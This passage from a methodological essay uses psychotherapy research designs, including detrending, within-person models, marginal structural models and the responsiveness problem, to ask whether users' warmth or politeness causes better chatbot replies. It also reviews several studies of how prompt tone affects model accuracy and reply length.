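Some of the same researchers have since come to favour detrending more. Falkenstroem, Solomonov and Rubel (2023), in *To Detrend, or Not to Detrend, That Is the Question*, simulated therapy data that included a treatment effect. Ignoring trends biased the estimates in some conditions, while detrending didn't bias them in any of the models. In data from a real study, the models that separated out trends fitted better and showed no significant effect of the proposed mechanism, whereas models without trends showed a significant effect.

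This strengthens the case for detrending, though it doesn't fully answer the objection from 2017. Simulated data follow whatever process the researcher builds in, so simulations can show which method works if trends have a separate cause, but not whether trends in real patients have one. A good fit can't show that either, because a line can describe steady improvement well whatever produced it.

Detrending also distorts short series, especially when a researcher fits each person's line first and then analyses the residuals. With five independent scores per person, centring alone produces a false persistence of -0.25, and also subtracting a fitted line makes it -0.46.

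A long chat has the same ambiguity. Over twenty turns on one project, the replies may improve because the context contains more of the project, while the user becomes friendlier from getting used to the model. Detrending would then be right. But if friendliness leads the user to explain more, and the better replies make the user friendlier still, detrending would remove the effect the researcher wants to measure. Reporting estimates with and without detrending at least shows how much the result depends on this choice.

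### Is a within-person estimate more causal?

Psychologists disagree about how much comparing each person with themselves helps identify causes. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, defends switching to models that include stable traits. Rohrer and Murayama argue that the distinction between within-person and between-person data is useful but doesn't decide whether an estimate is causal.

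Causal inference doesn't require within-person data. A researcher can randomly assign some people to be talkative for a day and others to be quiet. Because the assignment is random, the difference in average happiness between the groups estimates the average effect of talkativeness, even though each person is measured once and nobody is compared with themselves.

Within-person data aren't enough to establish cause either. People may be happier on their talkative days because those are the days when they go to parties. Centring each person's data on their own average removes stable traits, but not the effect of a party on a particular day. Using the next day's happiness and controlling for today's may not work either, since a party can make someone talkative at once and happier gradually over several days. Similarly, a cheerful chat message may come with an easy request, which could itself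 explain the better output.

Still, Rohrer and Murayama think repeated measurements can be very helpful, because researchers no longer have to assume they have measured every stable confounder. An analysis of repeated measurements will often be less wrong than one based on a single measurement per person.

Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022), in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*, are more sceptical of the new models. Their simulations confirmed that the ordinary cross-lagged model gives biased results when there are unmeasured confounders. But the models with random intercepts also gave biased results when the data didn't follow their assumptions, such as those about the form a person's lasting influence takes. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies directly to Lucas, arguing that measuring the likely confounders and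 adjusting for them is often a reasonable alternative, and that it is premature to recommend always including random intercepts.

The assumptions can fail when a temporary state lasts longer than the study. If a study covers three weeks of a two-month depression, the model would assign the depression to the person's baseline. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*, examine how the random-intercept model can show stable differences that don't exist. *Inconclusive prospective associations between self-esteem and internalizing symptoms* reanalysed data from a study that had used this model to conclude that self-esteem and symptoms such as anxiety reduce each other. In the reanalysis, they appeared to reduce or increase each other depending on the model.

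Defenders of the ordinary model also point out that many psychological theories concern lasting differences, such as what years of low self-esteem do to a person, and that a within-person model leaves those differences out. Hamaker (2023) replies in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that both sides have concentrated too narrowly on how to model correlational data. Hamaker wants researchers to state more clearly their question and how fast the process works, and to consider other designs.

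This advice settles part of the dispute over user warmth. The popular claim that adding courtesy to a message improves the reply is about a change in one person's behaviour from one moment to the next, so a within-person estimate fits it better than a comparison of friendly and unfriendly people. Whether months of friendliness improve replies through stored memory is a question about a lasting difference, and centring could remove that effect.

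### When earlier quality is both a cause and a result

All the methods so far have difficulty with questions about several turns at once, such as how much better the replies would be if a user stayed warm throughout. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Causal Estimands* calls the combined effect of such a sequence a *joint effect*. It is hard to estimate because the quality of an earlier reply is both a confounder and a result of the user's earlier warmth. A good first reply makes the user's second message warmer and the second reply better, so a researcher ought to control for it. But the first reply may be good because the first message was warm, and controlling for it would then remove part of that message's effect.

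In a hypothetical set of 1,000 two-turn conversations, the tone of the first message, warm or plain, is assigned at random. Warm first messages get a good reply 80% of the time, and plain first messages get one 40% of the time. Users write a warm second message after 75% of the good replies and 25% of the bad ones. The second reply scores 8 if the first reply was good and 4 if it was bad, whatever the tone of the second message.

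| First message | First reply | Warm second message | Plain second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Good | 300 | 100 |
| Warm | Bad | 25 | 75 |
| Plain | Good | 150 | 50 |
| Plain | Bad | 75 | 225 |

If everyone sent two warm messages, 80% of the first replies would be good and the second replies would average 7.2. If everyone sent two plain messages, the second replies would average 5.6. The joint effect of warmth in both messages is therefore 1.6 points, all of it due to the first message.

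The 325 users who were warm twice averaged 7.7, and the 275 who were plain twice averaged 4.7. This difference of 3.0 is almost double the true effect, because most warm users who got a bad first reply stopped being warm. Holding the first reply fixed wrongly reduces the difference to zero, because warmth worked only through that reply.

Epidemiologists developed *marginal structural models*, which solve this by reweighting the conversations instead of holding the earlier reply fixed. Each conversation's weight is one divided by the probability that its user would choose the tone they did, given what had happened so far. Users send a warm second message with probability 0.75 after a good reply, so a conversation where that happens gets a weight of 1/0.75, or 1.33. After a bad reply the probability is 0.25, so the weight is 4.

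The 300 conversations with two warm messages and a good first reply now count as 400, and the 25 with a bad first reply count as 100. That restores the 80% rate of good first replies that a warm first message produces, and gives an average of 7.2. The same calculation for users who were plain twice gives 200 good first replies and 300 bad ones, with an average of 5.6. The difference is 1.6, the correct value. In the reweighted data, the first reply no longer predicts the tone of the second message, so it isn't a confounder, but it can still pass on the effect of the first message.

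For longer conversations, researchers multiply the weights from all the turns. They usually put a second probability on top to stop the product from becoming too large:

$$sw_i = \prod_{t} \frac{P(W_{it} \mid \text{earlier } W)}{P(W_{it} \mid \text{earlier } W,\ \text{earlier } Q,\ L_{it})}$$

$L_{it}$ stands for other confounders measured up to that point, such as the difficulty of the new request. The numerator is the probability of the user's tone given only their earlier tone, and the denominator is the probability given their earlier tone, the earlier replies and the other confounders. A user whose tone didn't depend on the earlier replies or the other confounders would get a weight of 1.

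The last step is a weighted regression for the average quality that a given sequence of tones would produce. With two turns, it is

$$E[Q_2(w_1, w_2)] = \theta_0 + \theta_1 w_1 + \theta_2 w_2$$

where each $w$ is 1 for a warm message and 0 for a plain one. In the example, $\theta_1$ is 1.6 and $\theta_2$ is 0.

Marginal structural models assume *no unmeasured confounding*. Among conversations with the same recorded history, users who chose to be warm and users who didn't would have to receive equally good replies if they used the same tone. An unrecorded difference in skill would break this assumption. Fixed effects can remove the influence of stable differences in skill without measuring them, but marginal structural models can't, so the two methods protect against different problems.

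Weighting also requires some users to take each tone after every kind of conversation history. If nobody is ever warm after an insulting reply, weighting cannot be used to estimate what would have happened if they had been warm. If only one user in fifty is warm after such a reply, that user's conversation gets a weight of 50 before any adjustment, and a few such conversations can dominate the result.

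Rohrer and Murayama call the approach particularly promising and say that psychologists have been slow to recognise it. In *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures*, Mulder, Luijken and colleagues (2024) compare it with the models psychologists normally use. Critics say those models rely on many unnecessary assumptions about the form of the relationships between variables. Weighting needs fewer of these assumptions, but the researcher still has to estimate the probability of each tone correctly.

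It also needs accurate grades for the earlier replies. Suppose the grader in the example misgrades one in five first replies at random. The weights then remove only about a fifth of the bias, and the estimated joint effect is 2.7 points instead of 1.6.

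## How far do designs from psychotherapy fit conversations with a model?

Researchers can apply lagged models, personal baselines and weighting to chat logs, but the alliance studies that use these methods test whether a good relationship helps the patient. The equivalent for chatbots would be to test whether users who get on well with a model end up better off. Popular advice about politeness is instead about whether the model performs better when the user treats it warmly. The equivalent claim about therapy is that therapists work better when their patients are nice to them.

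The correlation of 0.278 that Flückiger and colleagues found between alliance and outcome therefore isn't even a rough estimate for chats. A patient who trusts her therapist may speak more openly or practise more between sessions, and so get better even if the therapist does nothing differently.

### Do friendly patients get better therapy?

A few studies have looked at the therapist's performance. Maaß, Witthöft and colleagues (2025), in *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions*, followed 114 patients with depression and 67 trainee therapists through 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behaviour therapy. Independent psychologists rated every fourth session. They scored the patient's conduct on ten items, such as friendliness to the therapist, attention and openness. They also scored the therapist's competence on fourteen items, such as setting an agenda. The analysis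 used the random-intercept model, which compares each patient with their own usual level.

When patients behaved better than usual, their therapists were also more competent than usual in the same session, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.49. Patients who generally behaved better also had more competent therapists (a correlation of 0.47). But patients' behavior in one rated session did not predict their therapists' competence in the next, nor did competence predict later behavior.

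The clinic assigned patients to therapists at random, so the 0.47 is unlikely to come from pleasant patients choosing better therapists. It could mean that patients affect therapists, that therapists affect patients, or that raters let one score influence the other. Maaß and colleagues take the last possibility seriously because the same person gave both scores at the same time. The therapists' ratings also suggest this. When therapists rated both the patient's conduct and the alliance, each predicted the other at the next session (0.11 and 0.08), but when patients rated the alliance, no consistent pattern appeared.

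Maaß and colleagues' data also contain a randomised test of the reverse effect, that of therapists' competence on patients' conduct. Half of the therapists received written feedback during treatment, which raised their competence by 0.55 to 0.88 standard deviations in the later rated sessions. If competence improved conduct as strongly as the same-session correlations suggest, their patients' conduct should have improved by about 0.3 standard deviations. It was never more than 0.13 better than that of the other patients, and in one session it was worse. A sample of 114 patients can't rule out a modest effect, but this is evidence against a strong one.

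Patients were not assigned to be friendly or rude, so only the lagged result tests whether a patient's friendliness affects the therapist's later performance, and it is weak evidence of no effect. A therapist who did better than usual in one rated session was no more likely to do better than usual in the next, four sessions later. Whatever made a session good had worn off by then, so an effect of friendliness that lasted a week would not have shown up.

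Maaß and colleagues describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. In Foley and colleagues' study of 35 depressed patients, supervisors rated therapists as less competent when their patients were hostile, impatient or defensive. Foley and colleagues warned that these ratings were not independent of how difficult the patient was. Weck and colleagues found no significant correlation between 85 patients' behavior in the first session and their therapists' competence in the sixth. Graders have to see the patient to judge how a therapist handles that patient, but chat researchers can hide the user's messages from graders.

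The ten-item scale also combines friendliness and initiative into a single score for good conduct, which can hide important differences between them. In a study of 386 patients by Huber and colleagues, which Maaß and colleagues also describe, patients who took more initiative than usual later reported a weaker alliance, but their symptoms improved. A user who challenges a model's answers may likewise be less friendly and get better work from it.

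### When people help where help is needed

Even well-timed measurements can mislead if people adjust their behaviour to what the other person needs. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998) call this adjustment responsiveness and argue, in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, that it undermines many attempts to correlate what therapists do with how their clients fare.

Their example is a cognitive therapist who works on depressed clients' negative self-image. Some clients need a lot of this work and others need little. If every client gets the right amount, the amount won't predict the outcome, even if all of them would have done badly without it. If the clients with the worst self-images are also the hardest to treat, they will get the most work and still do worst, so a helpful technique will correlate with poor outcomes. *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy* (Kramer and Stiles, 2015) gives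 a similar case, in which therapists repeat their interpretations more often to clients with little insight, who tend to improve less.

This kind of adjustment appears in therapists' messages. *Therapist-patient correspondence in internet-based CBT for chronic pain* reports that patients who asked more about the treatment material got more explanation from their therapists (a correlation of 0.45) and less prompting (-0.51). If the patients who ask most are those who find the treatment hardest, explanation could appear to make patients worse.

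Chat users can be responsive too. The student who patiently reassured ChatGPT while it failed a logic quiz was friendlier because the model was doing badly. Suppose that encouragement really does help, raising the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and that users mostly give it to a model that is struggling:

| | With encouragement | Without encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Model is struggling | 32 of 80 succeed (40%) | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) |
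| Model is doing well | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) | 64 of 80 succeed (80%) |
| All conversations | 50 of 100 succeed (50%) | 70 of 100 succeed (70%) |

Encouragement helps in both rows, but overall it is associated with a success rate 20 points lower. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, as when a medicine looks harmful because sicker people take more of it.

Comparing conversations within each row gives the right answer, and a lagged model attempts this by holding the quality of the previous reply fixed. But this only works if the grades correctly identify which conversations were going badly. If a grader misjudges one conversation in five, encouragement still appears to lower the success rate by 12 points. Users may also notice trouble that no grade of the last reply would capture, such as neat code that takes the wrong approach.

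The confounders in earlier sections, such as easy tasks, mostly make warmth look more useful than it is, but responsiveness can make warmth look useless or harmful. A log in which warmth doesn't predict quality is therefore weak evidence that warmth has no effect.

A positive correlation can mislead as well. Stiles and colleagues point out that more of something helps only while people have too little of it, so the correlation reflects the size of the shortage, not how important the thing is. If most users already gave a model all the encouragement it could benefit from, giving more would add nothing.

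Stiles and colleagues also offer a reason why the alliance predicts outcomes when most specific techniques don't. An alliance questionnaire collects evaluations. For example, patients who say that they and their therapist agree on what to work on are partly judging whether the therapist did the right thing at the right time. A count of techniques or friendly gestures records only what the therapist did. They cite a study in which Hill and colleagues expected therapists' smiles and nods to predict good outcomes but found that they didn't. Hill and colleagues suggested that the timing of a smile might matter more than the number of smiles.

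A user's rating of rapport is an evaluation, while user warmth can be measured by counting the thank-yous in a conversation. If a study found that rapport ratings predict good replies and thank-yous don't, that wouldn't show that rapport has a larger effect than politeness. Users who rate rapport highly may just be reporting that the replies suited them.

Responsiveness can still affect experiments. Stiles and colleagues describe work in which Cox, Rutter and Holbrook had interviewers use four contrasting styles with mothers of children referred for treatment. All four styles drew out similar amounts of information and feeling because the interviewers and the mothers adjusted in other ways. Similarly, chat users who agree to stop being polite might put more effort into writing clear instructions. Researchers can prevent this by writing the messages themselves or, unlike in therapy, by replaying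 a recorded chat with one message changed.

Psychotherapy researchers have been slow to deal with the problem. Kramer and Stiles read 178 works that cited the 1998 paper and found that 120 acknowledged responsiveness without proposing a way to handle it. In a chat log, researchers can partly correct for it by recording signs of need that appear before each user message, such as a failed test or a repeated error, and including them among the confounders.

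### Separating the user's part from the model's

A correlation between alliance and outcome can come from differences between patients or between therapists. Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007), in *Untangling the Alliance-Outcome Correlation*, separated the two using data on 331 patients and 80 therapists at American university counselling centres. Patients rated the alliance before their fourth session, and rated their symptoms before treatment and at their last session.

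The method is the same as centring each person's scores, with the therapist in place of the person. Write $A_{ij}$ for the alliance rating of patient $i$ with therapist $j$, $\bar{A}_j$ for that therapist's average across patients, and $\bar{A}$ for the overall average. The final symptom score is then

$$S_{ij} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_P (A_{ij} - \bar{A}_j) + \gamma_T (\bar{A}_j - \bar{A}) + \text{intake symptoms} + u_j + e_{ij}$$

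The coefficient $\gamma_P$ comes from comparing patients who see the same therapist, and $\gamma_T$ comes from comparing therapists with one another. The terms $u_j$ and $e_{ij}$ cover the remaining differences between therapists and between patients, respectively.

| | Change in final symptoms per alliance point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients of the same therapist ($\gamma_P$) | -0.08 | -0.18 to 0.02 |
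| Different therapists ($\gamma_T$) | -0.33 | -0.49 to -0.17 |

Therapists whose patients generally reported good alliances had better results. Patients of a therapist one standard deviation above average on alliance finished 5.8 points lower on a symptom scale that runs from 0 to 180. Among patients of the same therapist, those who rated the alliance higher did not do significantly better.

Baldwin and colleagues use this difference to argue that the alliance isn't just a by-product of early improvement. If it were, patients who improved early would have both better alliances and better outcomes, whether the improvement came from a good therapist or an easily treated problem, and the two coefficients would be about equal. But the difference could also arise because therapists with better technical skills have both happier patients and better results, even if the alliance contributes nothing.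 The counselling centres also didn't assign patients at random.

Later studies don't clearly support this pattern. In a dissertation on the same question, Coyne writes that the few studies that made this split had mixed results. The meta-analysis *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, which covers 827 effect sizes, describes the earlier findings similarly.

Advice to users depends on whether reply quality varies with warmth between models or among users of the same model. Suppose chat data resembled Baldwin and colleagues' results, so that models with warmer users gave better replies, but warmer users of the same model did not get better replies than its other users. It would then be good advice to choose a better model, but there would be no evidence that saying please improves replies.

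Chat data could support a finer split. Each patient in the counselling study saw one therapist, so a high alliance rating might mean that the patient gets on with therapists in general or that these two people suited each other. A chat user can try several models. The warmth of user $i$ towards model $j$ in conversation $k$ is then

$$W_{ijk} = \mu + U_i + M_j + P_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. Quality has the same four other parts, and each part of warmth can correlate with the matching part of quality.

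| Part | What a positive correlation means |
|---|---|
| User ($U$) | Friendly users get better replies from every model |
| Model ($M$) | Models that people treat more warmly give better replies |
| Pairing ($P$) | Users get better replies from a model they are unusually friendly to |
| Conversation ($e$) | A user gets better replies from the same model in friendlier conversations |

The conversation part comes closest to the popular advice, but easy tasks or an effect of output quality on rapport can also produce it. Estimating all four parts requires users who each try several models, models with many users, and several conversations for each user-model pair. The Chatbot Arena data lack user identifiers, so they can't be used to separate these parts.

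Adding users doesn't make up for having too few models, because the model part has only one data point per model. That is why Zeng and colleagues' comparison of apologies and hostility across 24 models was so imprecise, despite the huge number of conversations. Assigning models at random and hiding their names would also help. Otherwise, people may take their hardest problems to the model they like most, which would make the pairing part look worse than it is.

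### Alliance with an automated program

Patients also form something like an alliance with software. *Evidence for Bidirectional, Cross-Lagged Associations Between Alliance and Psychological Distress* (2024) followed 302 people for four weeks as they used a meditation app with no human guide. Of these users, 80% had raised levels of depression or anxiety. In a random-intercept model, when users felt a better alliance than usual, they were less distressed later (-0.09 to -0.10), and when they were more distressed than usual, they later felt a weaker alliance (-0.13 to -0.14). These effects are about as large as those in ordinary psychotherapy.

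This is some of the best evidence that alliance and distress affect each other without a human therapist. But we can learn little from such studies about the forward effect, because a recorded meditation is the same whether or not the listener likes the app. If the alliance reduced distress, it probably did so by changing what users did or believed. They may have practised more or had more faith in the exercises. A chat model could in principle answer a warm user differently, but the same link between alliance and distress could appear even if it never did.

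Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, studied CanRelax, an app for people with cancer. Its conversational agent, Lumy, follows written rules and coaches users each week in relaxation and mindfulness. Users rated the working alliance in week 4 and their distress in week 10. With initial distress, age, sex and expectations held fixed, a better alliance was associated with slightly less distress (a correlation of -0.18, 95% confidence interval -0.35 to 0.00).

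Agreement on tasks and goals accounted for most of this. The bond with Lumy, the part closest to rapport, had a weaker correlation (-0.10) that could easily be chance. Many users rated the bond near the maximum, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Schläpfer and colleagues also suggest that a bond may follow from early improvement instead of causing it. They can't determine which, because their analysis includes one alliance rating per user and doesn't adjust for improvement during the first four weeks.

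In the trial *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, an OpenAI language model wrote feedback on patients' homework about once a week, so the replies could at least vary. A psychologist checked every message but changed none. The researchers tried to fit a random-intercept model to the alliance and symptom scores, but they had too few patients and only three phases of treatment. Their lagged estimate from 86 patients therefore compares patients with one another, so lasting differences between them could explain why a better alliance predicted fewer symptoms.

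Another result from the trial makes the alliance estimate harder to interpret. Patients who got feedback did no better than patients who worked through the same material alone, although the confidence interval is wide (-4.69 to 6.60 points on the anxiety scale). If the feedback had little effect, a better relationship with the person who wrote it can't have helped patients much by making it better.

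The researchers also randomised what patients were told about the source, so some were told that AI feedback came from a human and others that human feedback came from an AI. Neither the true source nor the stated one had a detectable effect on the alliance. The deception worked only partly, since patients told that a human wrote their feedback rated the source at 46.5 on average, on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

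All three studies measured how patients felt, and none tested whether the program performed better for people who liked it. Independent graders could study this with the social anxiety trial's data by scoring the AI's feedback and comparing the scores with the friendliness of the preceding homework.

### What changes when the sessions are chats

Therapy patients can fill in a questionnaire every week, but a chat moves much faster and a questionnaire after every turn would disrupt it, so researchers usually have to judge warmth from the text. Symptoms also tend to be more stable than reply quality. In the social anxiety trial, symptoms in one phase of treatment strongly predicted symptoms in the next, with a standardised coefficient of 0.90, whereas the quality of a model's replies can drop sharply when the user changes the subject. Controlling for the quality of the previous reply therefore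 accounts for less than controlling for a patient's earlier symptoms.

Chat users can also leave more easily than therapy clients, and those who stay after a bad reply may be unusually patient. Suppose there are 200 warm users and 200 cool ones, half of each group has an easy task, and tone has no effect on the replies. Everyone with an easy task sends a second message. On hard tasks the first reply is poor, and 80% of warm users but only 20% of cool users continue. If second replies score 9 on easy tasks and 5 on hard ones, they average 7.2 for the warm users who stayed and 8.3 for the cool ones. Warmth appears to make replies worse because more of the warm users with hard tasks stayed. People also leave when they have what they came for, which could bias the comparison in the other direction.

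Weighting can correct this if the researcher knows what made people leave. The researcher weights each remaining conversation by one divided by its chance of continuing, so warm users with hard tasks get a weight of 1.25 and cool users with hard tasks get a weight of 5. Both averages then become 7.

Therapy studies also lose participants. Baldwin and colleagues could include only patients who came to at least four sessions, and Schläpfer and colleagues had complete data for only 117 of 277 users. In the social anxiety trial, only 96 of the 176 patients who received feedback gave final symptom scores. Patients with human feedback ended 1.15 points less anxious than those with AI feedback when the analysis used every available measurement, but 3.12 points less anxious when it used only patients who finished. Neither difference was significant, and the researchers warn that selection may have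 affected the larger one.

A patient usually sees the same therapist every week, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without telling its users. The social anxiety trial used OpenAI's o4 for the first weeks and GPT-5.1 after that. Because patients joined over several months and were randomly assigned, the switch didn't bias the comparison with human feedback, but the result applies to a mixture of two models. In a chat log, comparing each user with themselves doesn't remove the effect of an update, so the comparison also has to stay within one model version.

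An unannounced model update can also be useful because it changes the quality of the replies on a date that users didn't choose. If users suddenly become friendlier that week, the new replies are a likely cause. But the update may also have changed the model's tone, so users could be responding to that rather than to better answers.

Memory features make separate conversations depend on each other. Without stored memory, a model starts each conversation with no record of how the user behaved in the last one, whereas a therapist remembers earlier sessions. A researcher can then compare a user's friendly Monday chat with their curt Tuesday chat without worrying that Monday's friendliness affected Tuesday's replies. With memory on, it might, most obviously because people who feel close to a chatbot tell it more about themselves, and those facts are stored. Researchers can measure this by assigning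 memory at random, as Akbulut and colleagues did in the Google DeepMind trial, and checking whether friendliness in earlier conversations predicts better replies only for users with memory on.

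## Does changing the tone of a single prompt change the answer?

In all the chat logs so far, users chose their own tone. The simplest way for researchers to choose it instead is to send a model the same question in several tones and check the answers against an answer key.

Statisticians call this a *paired design*, because it compares each question with itself. Let $p_i(\text{rude})$ be the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly when the prompt is rude, and $p_i(\text{polite})$ the chance when it is polite. Over $N$ questions, the average effect of being rude instead of polite is

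$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p_i(\text{rude}) - p_i(\text{polite})\right]$$

Researchers send each version several times to estimate these chances.

The design rules out a reverse effect, because the researcher picks the tone before the model replies. It also rules out selection, because the same model gets the same questions in every tone, so question difficulty can't explain a difference in scores between tones. If replies are scored against an answer key, their friendliness can't affect their scores.

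### Two questions out of fifty

The best-known result comes from a Penn State study in which GPT-4o did slightly better when prompts were rude. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as maths, history and science, then put a phrase in front of each question to set the tone. A very polite prompt might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" They ran every version ten times. GPT-4o got 80.8% right with very polite prompts, 82.2% with neutral ones and 84.8% with very rude ones.

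With 50 questions, a gap of four percentage points is a difference of two questions. Dobariya and Kumar still found it highly significant because they compared the scores from ten very polite runs with those from ten very rude runs. But repeating the same 50 questions ten times does not increase the number of different questions tested.

Suppose GPT-4o always gets two of the 50 questions wrong when the prompt is very polite and right when it is very rude, while its other 48 answers never change. Every run then shows a gap of exactly four points, so a test on the run scores would show no uncertainty in the gap. But the only evidence about rudeness is that two questions changed in the same direction, which would happen half the time if tone had no general effect. Treating each question, rather than each run, as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval of about -1.6 to 9.6 points.

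The real data look fairly similar. GPT-4o got 40 or 41 questions right in every very polite run and between 41 and 43 in every very rude one, so the runs mostly repeated each other. The general formula for the uncertainty, with $R$ runs of each question, is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NR}$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is how much the true effect of tone varies from question to question and $\sigma_r^2$ is the random variation between runs. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra questions shrink both. A test on run scores leaves out the first term, so at best it shows what GPT-4o does with these particular 50 questions.

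That result did not hold up in a follow-up with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), which gave GPT-4o the same 50 questions. The model got 82.2% right with very polite prompts, 82.6% with very rude ones, and 80.4% with neutral ones, the lowest score. Tests on the run scores showed that both extremes beat neutral, whereas in the first study neutral had beaten very polite. OpenAI may have changed the model between the studies, but either way the original four-point gap is not a good basis for advice.

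ChatGPT also wrote the answer key, but errors in the key probably don't explain the first result. In the follow-up, the answers from OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano matched the key more than 99% of the time in every tone.

### Larger sets of questions

GPT-5-nano's near-perfect scores left it almost no room to improve, and a test that easy may not show when a model gets worse, so the scores are weak evidence for Dobariya and Kumar's view that more advanced models ignore tone. They also tried 570 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the list of tones. GPT-5-nano got 82.4% right with neutral prompts and 71.2% when threatened.

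Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 70.9% with neutral prompts but 60.5% with extravagantly flattering ones, which told it things like "you are never wrong". The model gave effectively the same answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar compared the tones question by question, and found that the ten-point drop was far too large to be chance. For GPT-4o and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy varied by about two points or less across all seven tones.

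In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in six subjects, using the polite and rude phrases from the first Penn State study. They averaged the ten runs of each question before comparing tones, so their confidence intervals treat the question as the unit of analysis.

Cai and colleagues compared three pairs of tones across three models and six subjects, making 54 comparisons, of which four were significant. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, so about three would be significant by chance alone. Some of the printed intervals are not centred on their averages, though the four significant ones are.

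The direction of the differences is more informative. In the 36 comparisons involving very rude prompts, the rude version did worse 27 times and better five times. Those comparisons overlap, because each rude score appears in two of them, but they don't support the idea that rudeness helps. The clearest drop was for Llama 4 Scout on the humanities questions, where very rude prompts scored 1.9 points below neutral ones (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.1). When Cai and colleagues combined the subjects into sciences and humanities, very polite prompts scored within 0.8 points of neutral ones, and none of those differences was significant.

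Changing a prompt's tone can greatly change accuracy on individual questions even when the average barely moves. In the Wharton business school report *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They ran each version 100 times on every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On some questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 60 percentage points, a gap too large to come from random variation over 100 runs. But "please" helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the differences cancelled out over the whole set. The Wharton finding on threats was similar, with no meaningful gain overall.

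Changing the tone of a prompt can change the answer to a particular question, but users can't tell in advance whether the new answer will be better.

It's also unclear whether politeness causes these changes or whether any small rewording would do the same. Researchers could test this by writing several phrases for each tone. If "kindly answer" helps on the same questions as "please answer", politeness is a plausible cause, but if it helps on different ones, the model is probably reacting to the exact words. Adding more questions to a study with one phrase per tone wouldn't resolve this, because the study would still include only one polite phrase.

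Earlier studies had also suggested that the effect depends on the model. In 2024, Yin and colleagues tested up to eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. According to Dobariya and Kumar's summary of that study, the rudest prompts, which called the model a "scumbag", made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 less accurate. GPT-4 got 76.5% right with the rudest prompt and 75.8% with the politest. *No Universal Courtesy* found differences between languages as well as models. Llama 3 was the most sensitive to tone of the five models it covers.

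### When the rude prompt also asks for brevity

Prompts that ask the same question in different tones can differ in more than tone. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) again used 570 MMLU questions and seven tones, but told the models to reason step by step before answering. They also made the opening phrases about equally long and measured reply length in tokens.

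| Model | Most accurate tone | Least accurate tone | Average reply length, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rude (89.0%) | Neutral (87.8%) | 223 (rude) to 291 (flattering) |
| GPT-5-nano | Very rude (87.0%) | Polite (86.2%) | 1,199 (rude) to 1,379 (very polite) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Neutral (90.1%) | Rude (87.7%) | 725 (rude) to 942 (threatening) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Neutral (88.2%) | Rude (85.3%) | 1,222 (neutral) to 2,195 (polite) |

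Accuracy varied by three points or less in every model, and no tone was best for all of them. The rude prompt was the best for GPT-4o and the worst for both Gemini models. The large losses from the earlier experiment had mostly disappeared. Flattery now lowered Flash Lite's accuracy by 1.4 points instead of ten, and threats no longer lowered GPT-5-nano's. Letting the models write out their reasoning may have made them less sensitive to tone, but the phrases had changed too, so this comparison can't show which change mattered.

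Reply length varied much more. Flash Lite's replies were 44.3% shorter for neutral prompts than for polite ones. Model providers usually charge by the token, so this difference would affect the bill even where accuracy stayed the same.

But the phrases differ in more than tone. The rude one tells the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer "immediately", while the polite one asks it to evaluate the question "carefully". The rude prompt may therefore get shorter replies only because it asks for them. The neutral phrase has the same problem, since it asks for a single letter.

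An experimental change that alters several things at once is a *compound treatment*. Random assignment can't fix it, because the tone and the instruction always arrive together. The solution is to vary them separately, as in these made-up prompts:

| | Brief answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | "Please give just the answer. Thank you." | "Please check every step. Thank you." |
| Rude | "Just give the answer, you idiot." | "Check every step, you idiot." |

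Comparing prompts within a column shows the effect of tone, and comparing them within a row shows the effect of the instruction. Kumar and Dobariya's comparison of polite and rude prompts is closer to comparing the top right cell with the bottom left, which changes both at once.

Their examples suggest that the instruction could affect accuracy, since a model that writes less reasoning has fewer chances to correct a mistake. In one question, the task is to find the best angle for firing a ball from a cannon on a moving truck. With the rude prompt, Flash Lite used 435 tokens, applied the textbook rule for a stationary cannon and got the answer wrong. With the neutral prompt, it used 10,358 tokens to work out the ranges and got the answer right.

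Brevity can't explain all of the results, though. GPT-4o gave both its shortest and its most accurate answers to the rude prompt. Flash Lite wrote 35% more in reply to the rude prompt than to the neutral one, although both prompts asked for a short answer.

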